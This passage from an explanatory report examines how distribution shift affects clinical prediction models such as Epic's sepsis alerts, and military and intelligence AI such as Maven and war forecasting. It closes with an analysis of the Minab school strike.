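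*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotic orders as an input as another probable fault of version 1. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order reflects a suspicion they already have. Counting these late scores as predictions overstates the model's usefulness at every hospital, including those that supplied the training data. The use of antibiotic orders is a distribution shift problem only if hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe antibiotics, because the same order then implies a different risk of sepsis.

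The clearest sign of shift comes from the 2026 study, which ran version 1 at four health systems under one definition of sepsis and found AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Because the model's inputs and the formal definition were the same everywhere, the spread must come from differences in the sites' patients, routines and record-keeping. These figures don't measure how much performance the model lost relative to Epic's training data, since that would require the same test at the hospitals that supplied the data. They also can't be used to work out how much of the Michigan gap is due to the label, the antibiotics or shift.

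Other studies of Epic's tools found results similar to Michigan's. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the uncertainty range of Epic's own estimate. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models.

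### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it). Hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 encounters at Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), six hospitals of Emory Healthcare in Georgia, and MetroHealth in Cleveland. The researchers used real-time scores from the period immediately after version 2 went live at each site and ignored any score produced after sepsis began. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection and failing organs. To compare sites, they found the alert threshold that caught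 60% of septic patients at each one.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
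| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The thresholds are the most useful row for a deployer. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The sites differed this much even though each had fine-tuned the model before switching it on. No site in the study ran version 2 without fine-tuning, so its performance as supplied by the vendor is unknown.

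MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and specificity, but its PPV was lower than OHSU's because so few of its patients had sepsis. If the proportion had been 6.4%, as at OHSU, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 50%.

The differences in AUROC are probably due in large part to the mix of patients. Half of MetroHealth's encounters without sepsis lasted no more than about five hours. Many of them were presumably emergency visits for minor problems, and a model can easily give those patients low scores. OHSU's patients without sepsis stayed for a median of one day. Wong and colleagues also suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins outside the hospital than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay. A change in the mix of patients can lower a model's AUROC even when the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, as in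 the earlier example of the hospital with many patients over 80. Four sites are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

Laboratory speed caused some of the variation. In the first hour of care, the model cannot give a reliable score without a complete blood count, so the researchers excluded patients whose sepsis began in that hour before a count was available. This removed 30.1% of septic encounters at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. If the excluded patients are counted as missed cases, sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and to 54% at Emory. A buyer should therefore include the time to the first blood count in the operating conditions.

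The PPVs in the table count each hospital encounter once, but the model produces a score every 15 minutes. When the researchers counted every score above the threshold as an alert, they found that staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Alerts were also more frequent early in a hospital stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, an analysis of 31,951 stays, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later.

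Version 2 seems to have largely avoided the problem with antibiotics. When the researchers counted only scores from before the doctor's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, whereas version 1's performance dropped in the same test. Some circularity may remain, because under Sepsis-3 an infection is suspected when a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after version 2 went live, which suggests the effect was small.

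At the same four sites, version 2 had a higher AUROC than version 1 and roughly double version 1's PPV of 0.07 to 0.14. Epic changed the type of model, addressed earlier criticisms of its method and added local fine-tuning all at once, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the fine-tuning.

### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

The performance of Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke Health in North Carolina, varied less when it was tested in another health system. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

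This result shows that a sepsis model can keep its ability to rank patients in a different kind of hospital, even during the pandemic, but not that Sepsis Watch would beat Epic's model at Michigan. All of Summa's patients were in emergency departments, a setting that also favoured Epic's version 2, and the two studies tested the models on different patients. Duke's own team also took part in the evaluation.

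Even at Summa, false alarms would be common. Sepsis Watch had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of between 0.177 and 0.252. AUPRC is roughly a model's average PPV as the alarm threshold is lowered and the model goes from catching few cases to catching all of them. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, and a perfect model has an AUPRC of 1. Sepsis Watch therefore did far better than chance for a rare condition, but its scores still imply that most alarms would be wrong at many thresholds.

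### Decline over months and years

A model can also lose accuracy in the same hospital where it passed its tests. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time.

The study reports the AUROC and the *calibration slope*, a measure of whether predicted risks are too extreme. A slope of 1 is ideal. At a slope of 0.7, a patient whose predicted odds are 16 times another's has actual odds only about seven times as high.

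| System | Predictions | AUROC: validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 1,240,000 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 410,000 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 96,000 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk of a bad outcome from scans | 68,000 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

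In the first two systems, calibration worsened within six months while the AUROC barely changed. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. All four models came to overestimate risk, which matters wherever staff act when a predicted risk crosses a fixed threshold. The scan model lost more AUROC than any other system, but its calibration slope stayed closest to 1.

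Kopanitsa then looked for factors associated with the decline. In all four systems, calibration was worse in periods when more of the model's inputs were missing, and in three of them it was also worse when data arrived later. In the deterioration and sepsis models, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes. Changes in patient demographics, including age, had almost no measurable association with calibration in any system. If this holds elsewhere, a hospital that checks only whether its patients have changed will overlook the more common problem of missing or late data.

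Each system in the study supplied only about two years of monthly figures, and two measures that both worsen over that period will tend to correlate even if neither causes the other. The study also left out systems that the organisation had retrained or adjusted, so its results describe models that nobody maintains and may exaggerate the decline of models in general.

Performance was more stable in a German study. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, built separate models of sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury for a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre, with about 370,000 cases in total. They trained the models on data up to 2017 or 2018 and tested them on each later year up to 2021. None of the six models showed a statistically significant change in AUROC from one year to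 another. At the community hospital, the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.963 in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021.

The sepsis model's alert rate was less stable. In those same years, it rose from 11.9% to 17.2% of patients at the community hospital, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. That works out to an increase from about seven patients with alerts per septic patient to about ten. The researchers think the rate rose because patients' records had grown longer and so contained more data that could trigger an alert. At the heart centre, the alert rate did not change.

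Cabanillas Silva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models remained just as useful, based on a *decision curve analysis*. This method gives a model credit for each case it catches and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

Here N is the number of patients and p is the predicted risk at which a doctor would act. The community hospital's p for sepsis was 2.67%, so the penalty for a false alarm is about 1/36 of the credit for a detected case. Five extra false alarms per 100 patients therefore barely change the result. That is reasonable if a false alarm requires only a glance at the chart, but the formula does not account for nurses who stop responding because there are too many alarms.

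The German study's test was also easier than live use, because the researchers scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record was complete. Missing and late data, the main suspected problems in Kopanitsa's study, would affect such a test much less. Most of the German study's researchers worked for Dedalus, a company that sells hospital software.

The two studies agree, though, that a model's calibration can change while its ability to rank patients holds steady. At the community hospital, the calibration of the German sepsis and delirium models changed but their AUROCs did not. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compared seven types of model on national data from hospitals for American veterans and also found that their ability to rank patients held up over time.

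The largest drop in the literature comes from one of its weakest studies, *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Luchian, Salim and colleagues, 2025). Its models were trained to recognise infections that resist every antibiotic tested. The AUROC was 0.924 in cross-validation on the years 2020 to 2023 and 0.586 on cases from 2024, when the share of resistant infections had fallen from 75% to 38%. That fall cannot explain the drop by itself, because a change in prevalence alone leaves the AUROC unchanged. The test set had only 60 cases and, more importantly, the model's inputs included the antibiotic test results used to derive the label. A simple rule based on those results would have been right in every year, so the drop is probably due more to overfitting on 210 cases than to any change in the hospital.

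### The pandemic as a test of sudden change

COVID-19 changed hospitals' patients and routines within weeks. Finlayson and colleagues reported that the University of Michigan switched off its Epic alert in April 2020, when only version 1 of the model existed. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, apparently describing the same episode, write that the alert rate had more than doubled. This increase shows that a model can become unworkable before anyone has the outcome data to calculate an AUROC. It does not measure the loss of accuracy, because alerts also increase when more patients are severely ill.

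Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, used automated software to train 269 models that predict death after surgery from information available before the operation. They trained and validated the models on data from 102,666 patients at a university hospital in Munich from 2014 to 2019. They then tested the models on 4,802 patients from January to March 2020, before the first wave of COVID-19, and on 2,251 patients from April and May, during the wave.

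The average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and the average AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.07. About 1% of patients died in each period, so a change in prevalence cannot explain the drop in AUPRC. The mix of patients did change, because hospitals postponed planned operations. Obstetric cases rose from 19.0% to 24.6% of the total, and the share of patients for whom staff had ordered blood rose from 30.9% to 37.7%.

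The researchers had also tried to make the models more robust in advance. They gave older data less weight, trained only on the last six months of 2019, and rescaled the numerical inputs. None of this prevented the decline, which makes sense because the 2019 data predated the pandemic.

The size of the loss is uncertain because only 22 patients in the first-wave test set died. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.87 then has a standard error of about 0.05, which is as large as the drop itself. The paper reports very small p-values, but they come from comparing the two periods across hundreds of models tested on the same patients, and adding models does not reduce the uncertainty caused by having so few deaths. The decline in Munich is plausible and fits the Michigan episode, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-values suggest.

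An Amsterdam blood-culture tool gave the opposite result. It identifies emergency department patients who are unlikely to need a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues ran it on 3,035 visits from October 2021 to September 2022 (*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, 2023). Doctors could not see the tool's output, so it could not influence whom they tested or treated.

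The average AUROC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from earlier validations, although 328 patients had COVID-19 and no one in the training data did. The share of positive cultures was 13.4%, up from 11.5% in the training data. The hospital was relaxing its pandemic rules month by month, and the share of patients it admitted fell by more than chance would explain. The researchers used control charts, which flag months outside the usual variation, and found none for the tool's performance. The results up to February 2023 were similar.

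This is good evidence that the tool's performance did not collapse, but the charts could have missed a smaller decline. The monthly AUROC varied between 0.68 and 0.86 because an average month had only about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures. A real drop of 0.05 lasting a month or two would not have stood out from that noise. The researchers also set the limits for "usual variation" from the same year's results, so the charts could detect a change within the year but not performance that was poor from the start.

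The evidence on calibration is weaker still. The researchers infer good calibration from a Brier score of 0.10. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a positive culture, 0 for a negative one), so lower is better. But predicting a 13.4% risk for every patient would score 0.116, and a model that scores 0.10 could still be fairly miscalibrated.

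By late 2021, hospitals had been treating COVID-19 for over a year and a half, and the Amsterdam study did not test the tool during the first wave. The German evaluation did cover the first wave, and the models' yearly AUROCs showed no decline in 2020, although a yearly figure can hide a temporary drop in the spring.

### Which models stay stable

These studies followed different models in different hospitals, so none of them isolates why one model kept performing well and another did not. A few differences recur often enough to be worth checking in any new system.

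The kind of input may matter most. The Amsterdam tool uses age, sex, vital signs and routine laboratory values. The best Munich models used some similar measurements, but also relied on the reason for admission and the number of blood units and specialist consultations that staff had ordered. These additional inputs partly reflect hospital practice, which can change in a week, whereas a patient's temperature means much the same under any admissions policy. The antibiotics input in Epic's version 1 also depends on staff behaviour. Even physiological measurements cannot keep a model reliable if they arrive late or go missing, as Kopanitsa's deterioration model shows.

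The stability of the label also matters. Of the three conditions in the German study, calibration stayed stable throughout only for acute kidney injury. The researchers labelled it with a fixed rule based largely on laboratory values, but took the sepsis and delirium labels from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge. They suspect that coding habits changed. If so, part of the apparent shift in calibration came from changes in the records, and the models' predictions about patients may have been as accurate as before.

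Using a tool on a narrow range of patients also helps. The Amsterdam tool is used only on patients whose doctors already want a blood culture, whereas a sepsis alarm that scores everyone in the hospital every 15 minutes has to work for whoever is admitted.

Finally, whether a model appears stable depends on the measure. At the community hospital, the German sepsis model's AUROC was stable, but its alert rate was not. Readers can conclude little from a report that a model "remained stable" unless they know which properties the researchers measured and how small a change they could have detected.

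### What the published record leaves out

Published studies are an unrepresentative sample of clinical models, and they are biased in both directions. Developers have a reason to report that their product works well in new settings. The developers of Sepsis Watch, the Amsterdam tool and the German models all took part in the evaluations that found those models stable, while outside researchers produced the poor results for Epic's version 1. The Munich team, however, reported the decline of its own models. This pattern does not prove that the favourable results are wrong. Developers may also run their own tools more carefully than an ordinary customer would, in which case the results are accurate but won't apply to that customer.

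On the other hand, a widely used product that misses two thirds of cases attracts attention and follow-up studies, while few people write up a model that keeps working.

Most clinical models leave no record of their performance. Wong and colleagues note in the 2026 study that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. A hospital that never measures performance cannot report a decline. Hospitals that switch off failing models early produce no long-term data on them, so multi-year studies of deployed systems tend to include only the models that stayed in use.

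*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that the strongest evidence from live monitoring came from a small number of studies, mainly in rich countries and with a large share in radiology. *From Algorithm to Bedside* also cites a review of 232 prediction models for COVID-19 that rated almost all of them at high or unclear risk of bias. The hospital evidence therefore shows that large differences between sites and slow losses of calibration occur, but it is not enough to estimate the average loss in performance that a hospital should expect from a new model.

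### Testing medical language models for shift

The models above produce a risk score from a fixed set of inputs. Distribution shift can also affect language models that answer medical questions, but the figures for sepsis alarms do not apply to them, and many tests of their robustness measure something other than the effect of distribution shift.

Researchers commonly test a model by altering exam questions with known answers, for example by reordering the options or replacing the correct one with "none of the above". If the score falls although the medical content is unchanged, the model was relying partly on the format of the question. This resembles the search for shortcuts in X-ray models. However, patients don't write questions with a "none of the above" option, and the test measures distribution shift in practice only if the altered questions resemble what doctors or patients will type.

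Testing on later data comes closer, because it compares the period the model learned from with the period in which people use it. But the old questions may have been in the training data, which would inflate the old score. Suppose a model gets 90% of the old questions right and 60% of the new ones. Shift might explain the whole 30-point drop, or the model might have memorised old answers. To find out, the tester can divide the new questions by whether the correct answer changed after the model's cutoff date. Suppose the model then scores 80% on new questions about unchanged medicine and 40% on those about revised guidelines. Memorisation or harder questions could account for the drop from 90% to 80%, but the further drop to 40% on revised topics probably reflects outdated knowledge, which is a result of concept shift.

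The repeated GPT-4 radiology examination described earlier used the same questions both times, so it measured the consistency of the product, not distribution shift.

Conversation with real patients is the most realistic test and the hardest to interpret. Examination questions state the relevant facts clearly, whereas a patient may leave out the chest pain, describe it as indigestion or mention it only when asked. This change in wording and content is a covariate shift, but the task also changes, because the model must generate useful questions and the patient must understand its answer. A tester can separate the effects of these two changes by giving the same model a doctor's complete summary of each conversation. If the model reaches the right diagnosis from the summary but not in the conversation, the失败 was in obtaining or using the facts, rather than in medical knowledge. If it fails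 on the summary too, the tester can then check whether these patients' conditions differ from those in the examination questions. Using actors as patients makes the test cheaper and safer, but they follow scripts written with the diagnosis in mind.

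## Evidence from defence and intelligence

Armed forces publish much less about their models than hospitals do. No public study of a military model is comparable to the one that ran Epic's sepsis model at four health systems. The public evidence consists mostly of officials' remarks and journalists' conversations with anonymous sources. These often provide one round number without the test conditions behind it, and sometimes no number at all. In *The US Military's AI Can't Find Targets On Its Own*, Weisgerber reports that General Mike Holmes, head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said the algorithms searching drone video were not yet as reliable as the teams of people doing the same job. Holmes was speaking nearly two years after the Pentagon began using AI on the battlefield.

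### The Air Force experiment and the Maven figures

The best-known figure comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, who described an experiment to the news site Defense One in 2021. According to its article, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a target-recognition program did well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile when the sensor viewed the scene at a slant. The program then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly above. Simpson said that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90%, and he blamed the training data.

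The case looks like covariate shift into a region with no training cases, since a missile seen from above is still a missile. The misplaced confidence also fits the earlier example of the logistic curve. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the article cannot show which change caused the failure. The 25% could mean that three out of four marks were false or that the program missed three out of four missiles, which are different problems for a commander.

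Later accounts make the result sound more like a failure in combat. Military Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the first report describes a test with data from a second sensor.

The other widely quoted figures concern the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Military Times attributes these figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report.

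There is no human accuracy figure for bad weather to compare with Maven's. Analysts also see less through fog, so part of Maven's drop in accuracy may be due to images that contain less information, and only the rest to a shortage of such images in the training data. The overall figure also depends on the mix of test images. If the 60% is an average over good and bad conditions, and Maven was 30% accurate in bad conditions, its accuracy in good conditions would be about 63% if a tenth of the images showed bad conditions and 90% if half of them did.

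Both sets of figures are too old to be treated as the accuracy of current systems. Newer official remarks have been about speed. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude described an exercise called DASH-2, in which software proposed ways to strike a set of targets with a given mix of aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software worked about 400 times faster than human staff. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is 320 seconds per plan for people and 0.8 for the software.

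Not all of the software's plans would have worked. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that some proposed infrared-guided weapons without taking the weather into account. Claude described such errors only in general terms. If one in ten of the software's plans and all of the human plans had been viable, the software would have produced usable plans 40 times as fast as the humans. The errors may also have been unrelated to distribution shift, since a program that never receives a weather forecast will ignore the weather under any conditions.

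### An open experiment with simulated weather

Published experiments with open data can separate causes that are mixed together in the Maven figures. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu and colleagues (2025) used a drone simulator to take aerial images of a simulated city. The team included researchers from the US Military Academy and the Department of Defense. They trained six copies of the same object detector, each on 1,000 images. One copy was trained only on images of clear weather. Each of the others was trained on images with a high level of one effect (snow, dust, falling maple leaves, rain or fog) and low levels of the rest.

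The researchers then tested all six on three sets of 1,000 images in which several effects could be strong at once. They report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (P, also called PPV) and recall (R, also called sensitivity), or 2PR / (P + R). It is low if either is low.

| Training images | F1 on new images of the same kind | Mixed weather, set 1 | Mixed weather, set 2 | Mixed weather, set 3 |
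|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

On the first mixed set, the clear-weather detector lost 0.37 and the other five lost between 0.12 and 0.16. All six were tested on the same pictures, so the difficulty of the pictures cannot explain the gap. More than half of the clear-weather detector's loss therefore came from the lack of weather in its training data. On the second set it lost 0.53, but the others lost 0.36 to 0.41, so most of its loss was common to all six. The weather may have hidden the objects, or the detectors may have failed because none of them had trained on several strong effects together. A seventh detector trained on mixed weather would have helped settle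 this.

The type of weather in the training images mattered little. A detector trained on falling leaves did as well on the mixed sets as one trained on rain, possibly because every weather set also contained a little of every other type. The researchers also measured the statistical distance between the training and test images. Fog had an unusually large distance, 73.3, yet the fog detector did almost as well as the best detector on the first mixed set, so a large measured shift does not necessarily mean a large loss in performance.

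Ngu and colleagues also tried to catch errors with simple rules, such as one that pedestrians and vehicles should not overlap. On the second mixed set, the rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 0.16 to 0.54 but lowered its recall from 0.14 to 0.13. If these figures pool all 12,466 labelled objects in that set, the rules cut the false marks from roughly 9,200 to 1,400 and also removed about a hundred correct ones. That would save an analyst a lot of work, but the detector would still miss 87% of the objects, because the rules can delete marks but cannot add any.

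The experiment used one simulated city, one type of detector and four broad categories of object. It provides good evidence about the mechanism, but little indication of how much accuracy a military system would lose in snow.

### How opponents change the data

Weather does not respond to the detector, but an opponent does. To see the difference, divide the cases into kinds, such as launchers in the open, under trees and under netting. If kind k makes up a share πₖ of the launchers and the detector finds a fraction dₖ of them, the overall detection rate is

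D = Σ πₖ dₖ

Suppose a detector finds 95% of launchers in the open, 90% of those under trees and 40% of those under netting. In the test data, 80% of launchers were in the open, 15% were under trees and 5% were under netting, so the overall detection rate was 91.5%. If the opponent then puts every launcher under netting, the overall rate falls to 40%, although the detector performs as it did before in each setting.

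Unlike hospital patients, whose mix can also change for the worse, an opponent has every reason to look for the cases where a model does badly. A past detection rate is an average weighted by the kinds of concealment the opponent chose before knowing about the detector, and there is little reason to expect the same choices afterwards. The lowest detection rate for any one kind of concealment is a safer guide than the average, but only for the kinds that somebody has tested.

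The detection rate can fall even if the opponent doesn't understand the detector. An army that destroys every launcher it finds removes the easiest ones to detect first. In the example, an average of 8.5 out of 100 launchers survive the first search, and 3 of those are under netting. A second search with the same detector would find about 75% of the survivors, down from 91.5%. The true figure would probably be lower, because whatever hid a launcher the first time is likely to hide it again.

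Opponents can also use camouflage and decoys, which affect different measures. Camouflage changes how real launchers look, which reduces sensitivity. Decoys reduce PPV but not sensitivity. For example, if a detector marks 45 of 50 launchers and 15 other objects, 75% of its marks are correct. If the opponent then sets out 150 dummies and the detector also marks 120 of them, only 25% are correct. This is concept shift, because an image that used to indicate a launcher now usually indicates a dummy. New equipment may produce out-of-distribution inputs, for which there is no past error rate.

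The damage can also be missing from the records. An army learns about the launchers it found and the empty places it struck, but much less about the launchers it missed. A detector can therefore find fewer and fewer hidden launchers and still have a good record on confirmed targets, much as a hospital's records can look complete when doctors have tested only some patients.

Public accounts from Ukraine fit this reasoning but provide only limited evidence. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He considered it effective in massive offensives, where targets are not camouflaged. His company and the other Ukrainian drone makers that spoke to the outlet leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. Matviyuk's estimate is a manufacturer's impression,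 not backed by a test that others can examine. It also doesn't distinguish targets the camera could not see from targets that were visible but unlike the training data. Better training data would help only with the second kind.

Opponents can adapt only so far to avoid detection. A launcher under netting may take longer to fire, and a naval base cannot move under the trees. Because hiding can hamper an opponent, a detector that forces it to hide may be worth having even if the detection rate drops. Error rates from past operations probably stay accurate longest for large fixed sites, although an old record of such a site can be wrong for other reasons, as at Minab.

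### Forecasting from a handful of crises

Image detectors can be trained on thousands of examples, but an intelligence agency that wants a model to warn of war has very few, and collecting more intelligence will not produce more of them. Suppose an agency has records of 30 crises between rival states, six of which ended in war. The observed rate is 20%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. That interval covers only the overall rate of war, not the added uncertainty in predicting which crises will lead to it, and it is valid only if all 30 crises come from the same distribution.

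The data can look larger than they are. If the agency kept daily records of 30 crises that each lasted 100 days, it has 3,000 rows, but consecutive days of one crisis have the same leaders, armies and dispute, so for most purposes there are still 30 cases. If the developers assign rows at random to training and test sets, days from the same crisis will end up in both, and the model can score well by recognising the crisis.

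With so few wars, accidental patterns are easy to find. If 1,000 possible warning signs, such as a recalled ambassador or a rise in fuel purchases, were pure noise and each had a 50% chance of appearing in any given crisis, about nine would still look like good predictors. The chance that a sign appears in all six wars is 1/64, and the chance that it appears in no more than half of the 24 peaceful crises is about 0.58, so the chance of both is about 0.9%. Testing on held-back crises helps less than usual, because a fifth of the crises would contain only one or two wars.

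The crises also differ from one another. Calling up reserves meant something different in the age of railways than it does in the age of missiles, and a government that has watched others lose the advantage of surprise may prepare for its next attack differently. These changes are examples of concept shift. Going further back adds cases, but the oldest ones are the least likely to resemble the next crisis.

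Warnings can also alter the outcome. If an agency predicts that a neighbouring state will invade, and that state stands down after the agency's government threatens retaliation, the prediction will be recorded as a false alarm. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. The same problem arises when doctors withdraw life support, because nobody can observe whether the patient would have survived with it.

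Even a model with good measured accuracy would produce mostly false alarms, because wars are rare. Scoring 50 pairs of hostile neighbours each week for two years would produce 5,200 scores. If one war broke out in that time and the model had a specificity of 99%, the agency would receive about 52 false alarms and at most one correct warning.

A large language model has the advantage of broader training data, which covers many past crises in detail. But when tested on those crises, it may simply recall how they ended, so a fair test needs questions whose answers emerged after its cutoff date. Such questions accumulate quickly only for frequent events, such as a certain type of ship leaving port in a given week. An agency can check the model's calibration on hundreds of these questions to learn how far to trust it on ship movements. But good calibration there is weak evidence that the model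 would be well calibrated on questions about a war, which the test doesn't cover.

Training data are more useful for intelligence tasks that recur often, such as translating intercepted messages or counting aircraft in satellite images. In rare crises, a model may still help analysts find documents or list precedents they had overlooked, but its estimate of the probability of war deserves much less weight.

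### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Other outlets credit the same findings to Bloomberg. Many later articles repeat this reporting, so they add little independent evidence.

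Casualty figures differ. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported at least 175 dead. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168, while ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reports 168 students and 14 teachers. Military Times or ARY News may have confused the total with the number of students.

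The accounts agree much better on how the site and the American record of it came apart.

| Time | The site | The US record |
|---|---|---|
| Before the wall | Part of a Revolutionary Guard compound | Military facility |
| 2013–2017 | A wall and separate entrances cut the school off from the base | No correction |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings | No correction |
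| 2019 | An elementary school | An analyst notes the changes in a system with no link to the main target database |
| February 2026 | An elementary school with its own website | The target database still lists a military facility |

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds some reasons why the record stayed wrong. The target database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The article also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall and play markings had appeared, and its age alone would not explain the error. To catch the error, someone looking at the images also had to consider that the label might be wrong.

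The wrong entry went into Maven with the other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. With Maven, planners did in minutes much of the list-making that had once taken hours, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the proposed target, but The New Indian Express reports that confidence in its military classification remained high throughout. Reviewers who all start from the same record do not provide independent checks. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff heavily, and none of the remaining staff reviewed the site.

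On these facts, the error at Minab came from an outdated record. Even a model that perfectly ranked Revolutionary Guard facilities by importance would still have recommended the school as a target, because the input listed it as one of those facilities. Correcting that entry would probably have kept the school off the target list.

To attribute the failure to distribution shift, investigators would have to show that a model received current information about the site, such as a recent satellite image, and misread it because it differed from the training data. None of these press accounts describes such an event, but they do not exclude it, because the military has not disclosed which models examined which images. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for a computer-vision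 comparison of satellite images, and that it was unclear whether anyone did.

Stale records can amount to a shift when much of a database goes out of date. The label "military facility" then becomes a weaker sign that a site is a military facility, and any model that uses the label as an input faces concept shift. Even a small proportion of wrong entries is dangerous when there are many targets. If 99.5% of a database were correct, a list of 1,000 targets would contain five errors on average, and the chance of it containing none would be less than 1%. The proportion of stale entries in the American database is not public.

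People close to the events disagree about AI's role. Officials in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir denied responsibility for the data and for spotting faults in it, and said no evidence pointed to its software as the cause. Albergotti, drawing on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blames the humans who compiled the target lists, and argues that AI could have found the school by examining the imagery more closely or searching the internet.

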